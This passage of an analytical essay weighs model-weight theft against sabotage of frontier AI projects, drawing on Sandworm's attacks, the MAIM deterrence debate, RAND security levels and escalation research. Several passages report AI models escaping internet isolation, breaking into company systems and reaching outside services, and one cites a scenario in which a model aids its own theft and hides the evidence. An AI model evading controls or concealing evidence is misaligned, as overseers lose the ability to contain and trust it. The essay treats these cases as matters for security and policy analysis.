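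Maschmeyer tested this on five operations against Ukraine, at least four of them by Sandworm, a hacking group that belongs to Russian military intelligence.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2 months | Computers failed for some hours | Staff restored them from backups before the vote |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people lost power for up to six hours | Staff switched to manual control |
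| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months, including work on the 2015 attack | Part of Kyiv lost power for 75 minutes | The hackers made a basic error, and staff switched to manual control |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | About 500,000 computers in Ukraine stopped working | It spread to 65 countries, including Russia |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 victims, most of them in Russia | The hackers deliberately restricted its spread |

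Only NotPetya did measurable economic damage, costing Ukraine about 0.5% of its GDP, and the hackers lost control of it. The United States responded with sanctions on Russia. The two attacks on the power grid also suggest that repeated attacks may become less effective. The hackers spent another year on a more ambitious attack, but the grid operator had learned from the first one and restored power much faster.

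A state trying to stop a leader's next model would want speed, intensity and control at the same time. An operation that took 31 months would have had to start in August 2024 to be ready for the arrival of Agent-3 in March 2027. A faster, wider attack on software that most AI companies use might also hit the attacker's own companies. In a reply to critics, Maschmeyer (2022) added that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent, and few goals are more urgent than stopping a rival from gaining permanent superiority.

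The theory has weaknesses. Healey (2022) objected that it leaves out several key factors and so underrates what cyber operations can do. The evidence for it comes from one war, mostly from one group of hackers, and from before AI could do much hacking. An article in War on the Rocks argues that US Cyber Command is slow because it inherited its organisation from an intelligence agency used to working over months and years. It adds that some operations that take weeks or months could contribute within hours.

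AI could also do much of the slow work of studying a target, which would weaken the trade-off. Stuxnet took about five years to develop, and AI might have shortened that considerably. But the country with the best AI would benefit most, and a lagging state would face a defender that could use AI to search for intruders just as quickly.

### Big sites and fragile supply chains

Supporters of the MAIM thesis think the leader is much easier to hurt than this. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. They describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax. They also think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take much time and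 effort, and a company that tried would fall behind its competitors.

AI computing power is concentrated in large sites. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that one site in Texas, which OpenAI uses, has as much computing power as about a million of Nvidia's H100 chips. The site cost $31.2 billion and can supply its computers with 824 megawatts. Epoch worked out much of this from satellite pictures, so a foreign government can find it too.

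In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) estimate that building such a site underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre. The total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Expanding the site later to hold ten times as many chips would be extremely difficult, and spies and hackers could still get in.

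These are good arguments that a state could do serious physical damage, but they apply much less to cyberattacks. A building's size and heat make it easy to find and hard to protect from missiles, but they hardly matter to a hacker. Lax security does matter to a hacker, though by this Hendrycks and Khoja mainly mean that well-resourced states can access the companies' information, which makes theft easier. A saboteur also has to do damage that engineers can't repair in a few days.

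The recovery times at ByteDance and Meta, and the attacks on Ukraine, suggest that a cyberattack would more likely delay the leader by hours or days, unless the attacker could hide the fault or attack repeatedly. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, expect cyberattacks to disrupt a dangerous project so severely that physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

Blocking the chip supply would slow the leader gradually. The leader could continue a training run in progress on the chips it already had, but over the following months it would go without the new chips it had planned to use. A blockade would therefore do little for a lagging state that expected the decisive model within weeks, but it might help a great deal if the state expected a race of several years.

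The threat of sabotage could also slow the leader without any attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state that had to protect its AI projects from sabotage would have less to spend on research. Dean's forecast doesn't appear to include this effect, so the real slowdown could be larger than the 1% to 5% in the table. But some of that spending would also protect against theft, and a leader worried about spies might have paid for it anyway.

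### What a physical attack would cost the leader

Cotra's formula for research speed gives a rough estimate of the damage. If an attack destroyed a quarter of the leader's compute and the leader divided the rest as before, its research would slow by a quarter. That is five times Dean's highest figure for Chinese sabotage.

Repairs would also take far longer than after most cyberattacks. By mid-September 2026, six months after Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres, AWS was still replacing damaged equipment and had not restored its Bahrain region. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that it had also given up on recovering data held only in one of its three groups of data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Less severe physical damage takes less time to repair. At the Abilene site, winter weather disrupted the cooling equipment and put several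 buildings out of action for days, according to Tom's Hardware.

Most of Amazon's customers recovered long before its buildings were repaired, by restoring backups in other regions or copying data they could still reach. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, expect AI developers to do much the same. A developer could move its training elsewhere while it rebuilt a destroyed data centre. They add that developers may come to rely less on any single site as they get better at spreading training across several.

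Moving a frontier training run would be harder than moving a bank's software, because few places have hundreds of thousands of suitable chips idle. The head of one company that works with AWS told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity is. The leader would probably have to take chips from other work, such as serving customers, or get them from other companies.

A determined government could replace a leading company's destroyed data centres by giving it those of other companies, and the White House in AI 2027 already has a plan to do this for OpenBrain. Suppose China destroyed all of OpenBrain's data centres, which held 20% of the world's AI compute, but OpenBrain kept copies of its models elsewhere. The other companies' data centres would give it 30%. OpenBrain would lose time while it moved, and the other companies' chips might not suit its work as well. To slow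 the American project for long, China would have to hit those data centres too, which would mean a much larger attack on the United States.

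## How hard is each to carry out unnoticed?

A strike on several American companies' data centres would obviously be an attack on the United States. A lagging state that wants to avoid open conflict needs an operation that the leader either doesn't notice or can't trace. Secrets are the easiest to steal unnoticed. Copying a model's weights is much more likely to set off an alarm, though a thief who gets away with the copy can use it quietly. Sabotage can stay hidden for months if it does little damage, which limits what a cautious saboteur can achieve.

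### Getting in and staying in

The two operations usually start the same way, with an insider or a route into the company's network. Insiders may not be hard to find. The ten or so specialists in Dean's online poll estimated a 51% chance that an American government project with 200 top AI researchers would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even if the government selected people to avoid this. They estimated a 32% chance for a Chinese project. If every researcher were equally likely to be a spy, 51% would mean about one spy in every 280 researchers. At that rate, the leading American company would have about seven spies among the 2,000 or so people Dean expects to have access to important secrets there by the end of 2026, though Dean forecasts 20.

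Few of these people could also copy the weights or alter a training run. A thief needs access to the particular machines that hold the model. Getting into a position to do some harm is probably easier, because a training run also depends on power, cooling, spare parts and outside software, and the AI company controls only some of these.

Intruders who get in often stay for months or years. Threatpost cites an average of 312 days for attacks that exploit a flaw unknown to the software's maker, though not all of these are the work of states. In the SolarWinds espionage campaign, Russian intelligence got into a software supplier in 2019 and used it to reach American government networks. Nobody discovered this until December 2020, and the United States formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service four months later. In February 2024, American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers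 known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some infrastructure networks for at least five years. The agencies believed the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt those networks in a crisis.

These figures cover only intrusions that somebody eventually found, so the best-hidden ones are missing. On the other hand, few of the victims watched their networks as closely as a leading AI company might in a race.

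### Moving the weights

Copying the weights is conspicuous because the file is so large. Dean expects a leading model's weights to take up about eight terabytes at the end of 2026, as much as 1.3 trillion words of plain text. The thief has to get all of it out of the data centre, usually over connections whose traffic the company can measure. The company can set an alarm for unusual transfers or limit how much data may leave. A slower transfer is less conspicuous, but the company has longer to notice it, and the model becomes more outdated before the copy is complete.

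Secrets take up very little data. Dean counts a leak of one kilobyte a month as damaging. That is about 170 words of English, which a researcher could memorise and repeat in conversation. Dean points out that employees can probably reproduce secrets from memory, so a rival may get them by hiring someone, which network monitoring would not detect.

The leader might still miss a theft of weights. Ten participants in Dean's poll gave the American government a 46.9% chance of finding out within a month if a state stole a frontier model's weights in 2027. Dean adjusted this upwards because the government in the scenario is paying more attention to AI, and assumed that it would find out within four weeks. In *AI 2027*, an AI that monitors OpenBrain's network detects the transfer on the morning it happens, and the company tells the White House.

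With odds this close to even, either outcome would have been reasonable for the scenario, but much of the later plot depends on the choice. OpenBrain has a better model within about a month of the theft. If the theft had stayed secret until then, China could have used the world's best model undisturbed, and OpenBrain would have had less reason to tighten its security before a second attempt. The poll question was only about when the government would find out, and a company might know sooner. Nobody asked the participants whether the United States would also know which state was responsible.

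### Faults that look like accidents

A saboteur doesn't have to transfer large amounts of data, and can hide among the faults that happen anyway. Meta's engineers found about 80 failures a day with 100,000 chips. Four more a day would hardly stand out, but they would waste only about 1% of the training time. Doubling the failures would do serious damage, but engineers would start looking for a cause almost at once.

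Much the same probably applies to faults that make a model worse instead of delaying it. Developers test their models throughout training, so a fault large enough to matter to a rival state should show up in the results. The engineers may still blame the data or their own methods, as the Iranians at Natanz seem to have blamed bad parts. Dean's estimate that a hidden fault could set a project back by weeks or months fits this middle case, in which people know that something is wrong but can't find the cause.

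A hidden saboteur also has trouble learning whether the operation worked. A thief can check by running the stolen model, but a saboteur sees only that the rival's next model is late, which often happens without sabotage.

In July 2026, an early sign of a break-in at OpenAI could have passed for a breakdown. No state was involved. During a security test, OpenAI's own models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into part of the company's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An internal software service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's safety measures.

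### Working out who did it

The theft of a frontier model has few plausible suspects, because few states have both the skill to steal it and the chips to make much use of it. But in *AI 2027*, Russia and China are both trying to steal the same model, so the thief's identity should be less obvious than the story suggests.

Sabotage has more potential suspects than theft. Any state that fears the leader might try it, even one with no AI industry, and so might an angry employee. Since July, investigators also have to consider the company's own models. In the AI Futures Project's second scenario, a model lets China steal it and hides the evidence, so investigators who considered only foreign spies would miss the model's role.

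Governments can take months to accuse anyone formally, though they may privately have a good idea who was responsible much sooner. The formal accusation over SolarWinds came about four months after the hack was discovered. That is a long time in an AI race. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's research multiplier rises from 5 to 25 in four months.

A state that steals a model unnoticed can still reveal the theft by using it. If the state sold access to the model, the owner might recognise it by its response to a hidden passphrase, or by answers and odd mistakes that closely resembled the original's. Such resemblances are hard to turn into proof, as the dispute over DeepSeek's R1 showed.

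Research inside a guarded site is much harder for outsiders to spot. The leader might notice that its rival's models were suddenly improving faster, or learn about the research from a spy. The chance of a leak also grows with the number of people who work with the stolen model. Still, speeding up AI research, which Banerjee considers the most valuable use of a stolen model, is also one of the easiest uses to keep private.

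Being discovered is usually worse for a thief than for a saboteur who only wants delay. In either case the company cuts off the intruder's access, but if it also stops work to investigate, the saboteur still gets the delay. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model exploited a configuration mistake to send questions to an outside chatbot. A thief who got caught might cause a similar delay, but would lose the chance to steal the next model.

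### Using access that may work only once

In mid-2026, the fictional Chinese leaders decide not to steal Agent-1. They expect only one chance at OpenBrain's weights, so they wait for a better model, even though security may tighten first.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, built a simple mathematical model of this kind of decision. It covers both espionage and disruption, and depends on two properties of the attacker's access or tool. The University Record's *University researchers estimate best time to launch a cyber attack* defines stealth as the ability to stay undiscovered if the attacker uses it, and persistence as the ability to stay undiscovered if the attacker doesn't. If both are probabilities, and a later benefit counts as much as an earlier one, the attacker should act now when

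benefit today > (persistence − stealth) × value of still having the access later

An attacker who waits keeps the access with a probability equal to its persistence. An attacker who acts gets today's benefit but keeps the access with a probability equal to its stealth. The right-hand side is the attacker's expected loss from acting.

Suppose a state that does nothing has a 90% chance of keeping its access for another month. Stealing secrets might reduce that chance to 85%, so it would be worthwhile if the secrets were worth more than 5% of the access's future value. Copying the weights might reduce the chance to 10%, so the weights would have to be worth more than 80% of that value. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it makes sense for the fictional China to steal secrets constantly and save its one attempt at the weights.

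A similar calculation suggests that the Chinese leaders are right to wait. Agent-1 would have made Chinese research nearly 50% faster, while Agent-2 makes OpenBrain's 200% faster. If only the increase in speed matters, Agent-2 is worth four times as much as Agent-1, and waiting is the better choice as long as China has more than a one in four chance of keeping its access. Over about eight months, that means the risk of losing access can be as high as 16% a month. The real limit is somewhat lower, because this calculation leaves out what China could have done with Agent-1 in the meantime.

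When security tightens faster, persistence falls and the case for acting soon grows stronger. By Gizmodo's account of the model, Stuxnet had poor persistence, fairly good stealth and high stakes, so its owners had good reason to use it as soon as possible. Axelrod and Iliev also applied the model to cyberattacks by the Chinese military and to Iran's attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco. They were explaining past attacks, which is easier than predicting new ones.

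A state that can reach the machines holding a rival's model could often use that access for either theft or sabotage, although permission to read a file doesn't always include permission to change it. Either act may end the access, so a state that chooses one may lose the chance to do the other.

Theft is best timed just after the leader finishes training a model, because a half-trained one is worth much less. Sabotage meant to stop that model has to happen earlier, during training. A state that gains access partway through a training run therefore has to judge whether it will still have that access at the end, and sabotage looks better if it doubts that it will.

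Small faults are fairly hard to detect, so the rule favours introducing them early and continuing. A large act of sabotage will probably end the state's access, so the state should save it for when the leader is about to finish something the state can't tolerate. Players in the Intelligence Rising games behaved roughly like this, with some sabotage from early on and open attacks near the end. Using the same access for sabotage and theft is risky, because engineers looking for the cause of a strange fault may find the spy who was waiting to steal the weights. A state that wants to keep both options open needs two separate ways in.

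### The security forecast and the real companies

How long such access lasts depends on how quickly companies improve their security. Dean forecasts their progress on RAND's five-level scale. To reach a given level, a project must have a 95% chance of stopping the corresponding class of attacker from stealing its weights within two months. A project that doesn't reach the first level scores zero.

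| Date | OpenBrain's weights | OpenBrain's secrets | DeepCent's weights | DeepCent's secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2025 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| December 2026 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| April 2027 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| August 2027 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| December 2027 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

China steals Agent-2 while OpenBrain protects its weights at security level 3, which should stop criminals but not a state's standard operations. By August only a top-priority operation would have a good chance of succeeding, and by December even that should fail. China's best opportunity to steal the weights therefore lasts less than a year, though secrets stay vulnerable for longer.

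The last row looks optimistic. In his explanation, Dean has OpenBrain reaching level 5 for secrets in 2028, not in December 2027. The online poll gave only a 41.5% chance that a data centre the size of Stargate, OpenAI's giant computing project, would meet level 5 before 2028. In the earlier workshop poll, 17 of 27 specialists agreed that no company would protect its weights to level 5 without both legal pressure and government help. Fifteen doubted that a government could secure a whole AI project to that level in under six months, even if it made this its top defence priority. If they're right, theft will remain possible for longer than the scenario suggests.

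Security at real companies doesn't seem much better than in the forecast. Anthropic said in May 2025 that the stricter security standard it was adopting did not cover sophisticated insiders or state operations aimed specifically at the company. METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, an October 2026 Reuters story carried by KSL. Neither fact translates directly into a RAND level. But OpenAI's own models got past its controls twice in three months, so the company at that time probably could not have reliably stopped a hundred specialists with a year to prepare.

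OpenAI has since tightened its controls. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access. The Japanese report adds that OpenAI's strongest models keep testing this isolation, and that a job now stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. In September the monitors noticed the leak within 15 minutes, but the job ran for hours before OpenAI stopped it. A central system can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Dean had expected companies to restrict their data centres' connections in 2026 for fear of theft, but OpenAI seems to have done so mainly because its own models kept reaching the internet.

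Cutting training off from the internet hinders the theft of weights more than it hinders sabotage, because a thief has to get terabytes out. Sabotage only requires getting something harmful in, which an insider or a supplier may be able to do without the internet. Stuxnet damaged a plant that wasn't online. Isolation also does little to protect secrets that employees can remember and pass on outside work.

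Isolation also protects a model for only part of its life. Before releasing a model, OpenAI lets employees use it for their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI then relies less on isolation and more on monitoring and the model's good behaviour. This is also when a thief would most want the model, because it is finished and outsiders can't use it yet. The monitoring is aimed particularly at models that send confidential data to places they shouldn't. That might catch a spy who used the model to help with the theft, but perhaps not one who copied the weights without its help.

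Another of OpenAI's changes probably hinders both operations about equally. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI has changed the boundaries inside its network so that breaking into a single job no longer gives access to the internet or to other internal networks. A thief and a saboteur may both need to move between parts of the network.

### What AI attackers change

While companies have been improving their defences, AI has become much better at attacking them. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this on simulated company networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. By December two OpenAI models, working without human help, had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated network with much stronger protection and no deliberately planted weakness. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra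 solve Zero Energy* (2026) calls this a rapid advance.

AISI had spent five months building and securing the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

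The $10 million that RAND allows for a state's standard operation would pay for nearly 60,000 attempts at $168 each. An attempt on a test network isn't equivalent to an operation against a real company, but RAND's scale ranks attackers by their people, time and money, and AI lets them do more with each. A company that has kept the same defences since 2024 may therefore have fallen down the scale.

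The tests are much weaker evidence about secrecy. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network. AISI has also acknowledged that its earlier test networks had no penalty for setting off alerts. So the results show that AI can get into a well-protected network, but not that it can do so unnoticed. AI also can't get into everything. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which tested the model on real software and hardware, it solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, Elite.

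A lagging state may not have AI this good. AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in its 2025 cyber tests, and that the gap had narrowed by early 2026. If the gap stayed below ten months, a state could download an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra before the end of 2027. But AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent jumps in capability.

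Better AI attackers help both a thief and a saboteur break in, but once inside, they probably help the saboteur more. The thief still has to move a very large file past any limits the company has set on outgoing data. The saboteur has to cause a fault that looks like an accident, which takes a detailed understanding of the victim's systems, and AI can make that understanding much easier to acquire.

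The leader can use its better AI to look for intruders and repair flaws, so any access a lagging state gains is less likely to last. By Axelrod and Iliev's reasoning, this gives the lagging state more reason to use that access while it can. A thief may have to take the current model instead of waiting for a better one, and a saboteur who can act only once may have to do so before the most important training run.

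## Which is more likely to lead to retaliation or war?

A lagging state also has to consider how the leading state would respond if it discovered the theft or sabotage. Governments tolerate a great deal of spying, so a discovered theft would normally provoke a milder response than a missile strike would. Sabotage by software is closer to theft than to a missile strike in this respect, because governments have mostly answered it with sanctions or cyberattacks of their own. But these precedents come from disputes in which few people thought world power was at stake. A leading state that expects an AI model to determine which country dominates might respond to its theft much as it would to an attack.

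### Spying, intervention and force

No treaty bans peacetime spying in general. States outlaw spying by foreigners but spy on other states themselves. In 2015 the United States discovered that hackers had copied government records on more than 20 million people. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect and said the United States wouldn't have hesitated to do the same.

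The law is much stricter about doing damage. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other, but allows a state to use force in self-defence if an armed attack occurs. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice distinguished three degrees of hostile act. The first, unlawful intervention, means coercing another state over something it has a right to decide for itself, and the court put American funding of Nicaraguan rebels in this class. The second is the use of force, which included arming and training the rebels. The third is armed attack, which the court limited to the gravest uses of force. The United States, which would be the victim in most of these scenarios, has long held that any illegal use of force justifies self-defence.

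The best-known attempt to apply these rules to computers is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by international lawyers at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre. It isn't legally binding. It concludes that cyber espionage doesn't in itself break international law, although the way a state carries it out may. Under the manual's test, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a conventional operation that would be one. Wrecking the equipment in a data centre would therefore probably be a use of force, but stealing a model's weights wouldn't, however valuable they are. The first edition treats Stuxnet as a use of force, but records disagreement about whether it was also an armed attack.

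Much of what a careful saboteur would do is hard to classify under international law. Corrupting training data, or leaving chips idle for a week, destroys nothing physical. France said in 2019 that a cyber operation without physical effects might still count as force. It also regards cyberattacks on French systems as breaches of its sovereignty. Britain said in 2018 that it saw no separate rule against breaching sovereignty in cyberspace, so in its view an operation that fell short of intervention might break no rule. Intervention requires coercion, and it's hard to say what a state would be coercing its rival to do by secretly making a company's model worse.

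Stealing weights might break a promise that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made in 2015. They agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. A government that stole a model for its army could say this was ordinary espionage, but that excuse would be much weaker if it also gave the model to a commercial AI company.

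| Discovered act | Usual legal view | Typical response so far |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of data by hackers | No general ban; a crime under the victim's own law | Criminal charges, sanctions and expulsions, as after SolarWinds |
| Cyberattack with temporary effects | Disputed; possibly unlawful intervention | Sanctions, criminal charges, sometimes a cyberattack in return |
| Cyberattack that destroys equipment | Probably a use of force | After Stuxnet, probably Iran's later cyberattacks on American banks |
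| Missile or drone strike | A use of force, and an armed attack if serious enough | Often military force |

The law affects how much support a government gets for retaliating, though it won't determine what a frightened government does. A leading state that bombed a data centre to punish the theft of its model weights would have to explain to its allies why it had answered spying with force.

### Do cyberattacks escalate?

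Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether people judge an attack by its damage or by the weapon used. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), they described attacks on the United States to a sample of Americans, varying the weapon between cyber, conventional and nuclear while keeping the effects comparable. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack, even when they thought the attacks were equally serious. Kreps and Schneider call this gap a firebreak because it may stop a conflict from spreading from one kind of weapon to another.

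The public seems as willing to support retaliation for a cyberattack as for a conventional attack if the cyberattack kills people. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2021), Shandler, Gross and colleagues showed 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel television news reports of cyber or conventional terrorist attacks. Cyberattacks produced strong support for military retaliation only if they killed people, and anger explained the effect better than fear did. The study covered attacks by terrorists, not states, but it suggests that a saboteur who cut the power to a data centre and a nearby hospital would face a much higher risk of retaliation, if patients died, than one who corrupted a training run.

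These experiments measured public opinion, and leaders may think differently. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) came closer to testing how leaders decide, using a war game with 580 players. Learning that their own nuclear command system might be vulnerable to hackers didn't push players into using nuclear weapons first. Players with a secret way into the other side's system were the greater danger, because they became overconfident and planned more aggressive attacks on its nuclear forces. A lagging state with good access to a leader's data centres could make the same mistake, especially as it can't easily test whether its sabotage will work.

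Governments sometimes use cyberattacks to avoid more violent action. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, Donald Trump called off air strikes, and the United States reportedly attacked Iranian military computers instead. But in May 2019 Israel bombed a building where it said Hamas hackers were working, though the two sides were already firing at each other.

This record is reassuring about small operations but provides little evidence about large ones. Most past cyberattacks had modest effects, partly because the attackers wanted to stay below the point at which the victim would use force. If that restraint explains the mild responses, we can't infer from them how the leader would respond to a state whose hacking set it back half a year. Also, none of the attacks targeted something the victim regarded as the key to its future security.

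### Why a race might invite sabotage

Training a model breaks no international rule, but the MAIM thesis is that rivals will come to see some training as a threat to their survival. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues consider two outcomes of a bid for superintelligence, and a rival has reason to fear both. If the leader keeps control of the AI, it may gain weapons good enough to defeat its rivals, perhaps even by disabling their nuclear forces. If the leader loses control, the AI threatens everyone.

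Promises from the leading state don't help much. Hendrycks and Khoja, defending the thesis, argue that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. Delaney suggests that the United States could instruct its models not to help overthrow foreign governments or build a replacement model that lacks this safeguard. But the American government may not want to accept such a strict limit, and China would still have to check that the instructions worked.

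Hendrycks and colleagues conclude from this that states will disable a dangerous project before it finishes. They describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions. A state starts by spying on the project. It can then move to covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. The paper's diagram puts the theft of weights on the same rung as covert sabotage, although theft is customarily seen as just a kind of spying.

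MAIM is only loosely comparable to nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction deters a nuclear attack through the threat of retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on a threat to act before the leader has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore reject some of Wildeford and Delaney's objections about retaliation and identifying the attacker. A leader that expects sabotage may hold back even if it could never prove who was responsible. This is a fair answer on deterrence but a weaker one on escalation, because a leader that can't tell who sabotaged it may retaliate against the wrong country.

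Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. Their TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, predicts only that it will become the default as nations recognize the possibility. This weaker claim fits the evidence better, because although states can probably sabotage each other's AI projects now, the public record contains no clear case of one damaging another's frontier training run to keep the balance of power. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, according to most reports, Chinese experts don't see a moment of great strategic disadvantage approaching. They regard the competition as gradual and think using AI across the economy matters as much as having the best model.

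### Where is the line?

AI development has no obvious equivalent to an event as unmistakable as a nuclear attack, so Wildeford and Delaney expect a leader to advance in small steps, none of which looks bad enough to justify an attack. They compare this to slicing a salami.

Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at an intelligence recursion, in which a state has a huge fleet of AIs design the next generation of AI with no people involved. David Abecassis, another critic, objected that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for a rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts put this at months to years. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise line. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and that uncertainty seems to discourage rivals from testing it.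 Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries, whose pilots would probably behave more aggressively if they knew that nobody would ever shoot.

The proposed line is clear on paper, but a rival would have trouble telling when the leader had crossed it. METR found that AI already speeds up model development at Anthropic a good deal, while people still make the most important contributions. A company could move from there to full recursion gradually, by giving its researchers slightly less to do each month. A lagging state that acted now would be attacking a company for using its own product at work, but it would be too late to act once the researchers had no role left.

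### What can the other side see?

Jason Ross Arnold makes a related objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A state that relies on sabotage may miss a real breakthrough and lose its chance to act, or it may attack over something harmless. In one of his examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and mistakes this for a sprint towards superintelligence.

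Chips and data centres are fairly easy to count, but progress also depends on methods, which are harder to track. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because it needed much less computing power than they expected. Arnold also notes that spies have more to watch when work is spread over many companies and sites. Spying may be easier for China, since American companies are less secure and Chinese companies have close ties to a government that can watch their staff.

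Poor information is most dangerous when both sides know about it. Each may expect the other to attack on suspicion of a breakthrough, and conclude that it should attack first. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, Kreps similarly argues that the ambiguous period before AGI arrives raises the risk of miscalculation.

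Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely. They blame the race rather than MAIM, which includes proposals for inspections, talks about which projects are acceptable, and ways to verify where chips are. Their argument is only partly convincing because, although states would misjudge each other in any race, a government with a prepared attack and a policy of using it can turn a misjudgement into a war more quickly. Arnold also doubts that the inspection tools will exist in time.

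Better spying would help, but a spy close enough to tell whether a company had started a recursion might also be close enough to copy its methods. Arnold warns that the leader could see such spying as an attempt to win the race. The leader would probably remove the spies, and its rival would then know even less about how dangerous the project was.

### Would the threat work?

Three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), published the earliest major critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, within days of the thesis. They argued that a state that gave up its project to avoid sabotage would lose about as much as one that carried on until it was sabotaged, so it might as well carry on. By Mazarr's account, they also doubted that either country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence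 before the attack might be able to prevent it altogether.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. A series of small attacks would show the rival how worried others were and force it to spend more on protection. If it still refused to negotiate, other states would know its intentions and could justify going further. The threat of sabotage might also steer a company away from the riskiest methods, even if it kept building AI. This benefit is smaller than preventing superintelligence, but it answers the objection that giving up the project is as bad for a leader as losing it, because the leader could change its methods and keep the project.

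The argument about hundreds of sites is probably too strong today, because much of the frontier training happens in a few very large data centres. It would be more accurate in a long conflict in which the leader moved its work between sites.

The attacks a lagging state could get away with would do too little to help it. Hacking would probably delay the leader by only hours or days in most cases, and strikes that could delay it by months would be open attacks on a nuclear power. The 2018 US nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to significant non-nuclear attacks on civilians or infrastructure. Wildeford and Delaney take this to include a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, though the review doesn't say that a cyberattack alone would qualify. Few people would expect the United States to use nuclear weapons over a week's delay in training a model, but the ambiguity would matter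 more to a Chinese leader who was considering destroying several data centres.

Hendrycks and Khoja think opinion will move in the saboteur's favour as governments understand what superintelligence could do. They regard a bid for total dominance as the real aggression and sabotage as self-defence. But when Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, it also claimed self-defence, and the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. Israel knew the raid would be unpopular and went ahead anyway, so condemnation doesn't rule out such attacks, although Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to respond.

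Rehman and colleagues feared that the whole arrangement would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Wildeford and Delaney mention that the leader could instead promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, protect its data centres and hide its progress. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed limits. It could deter a cautious rival, but it would alarm one that already expected to lose everything.

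### Delaney's estimates

Delaney divides the argument into three premises, with the United States as the leader and China as the possible saboteur, and estimates how likely each premise is if the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | About 70% |
| China acts, and delays American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
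| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25%. Delaney describes this as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. But his second premise already includes that delay, so the chance of the delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The 25% is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also gives way.

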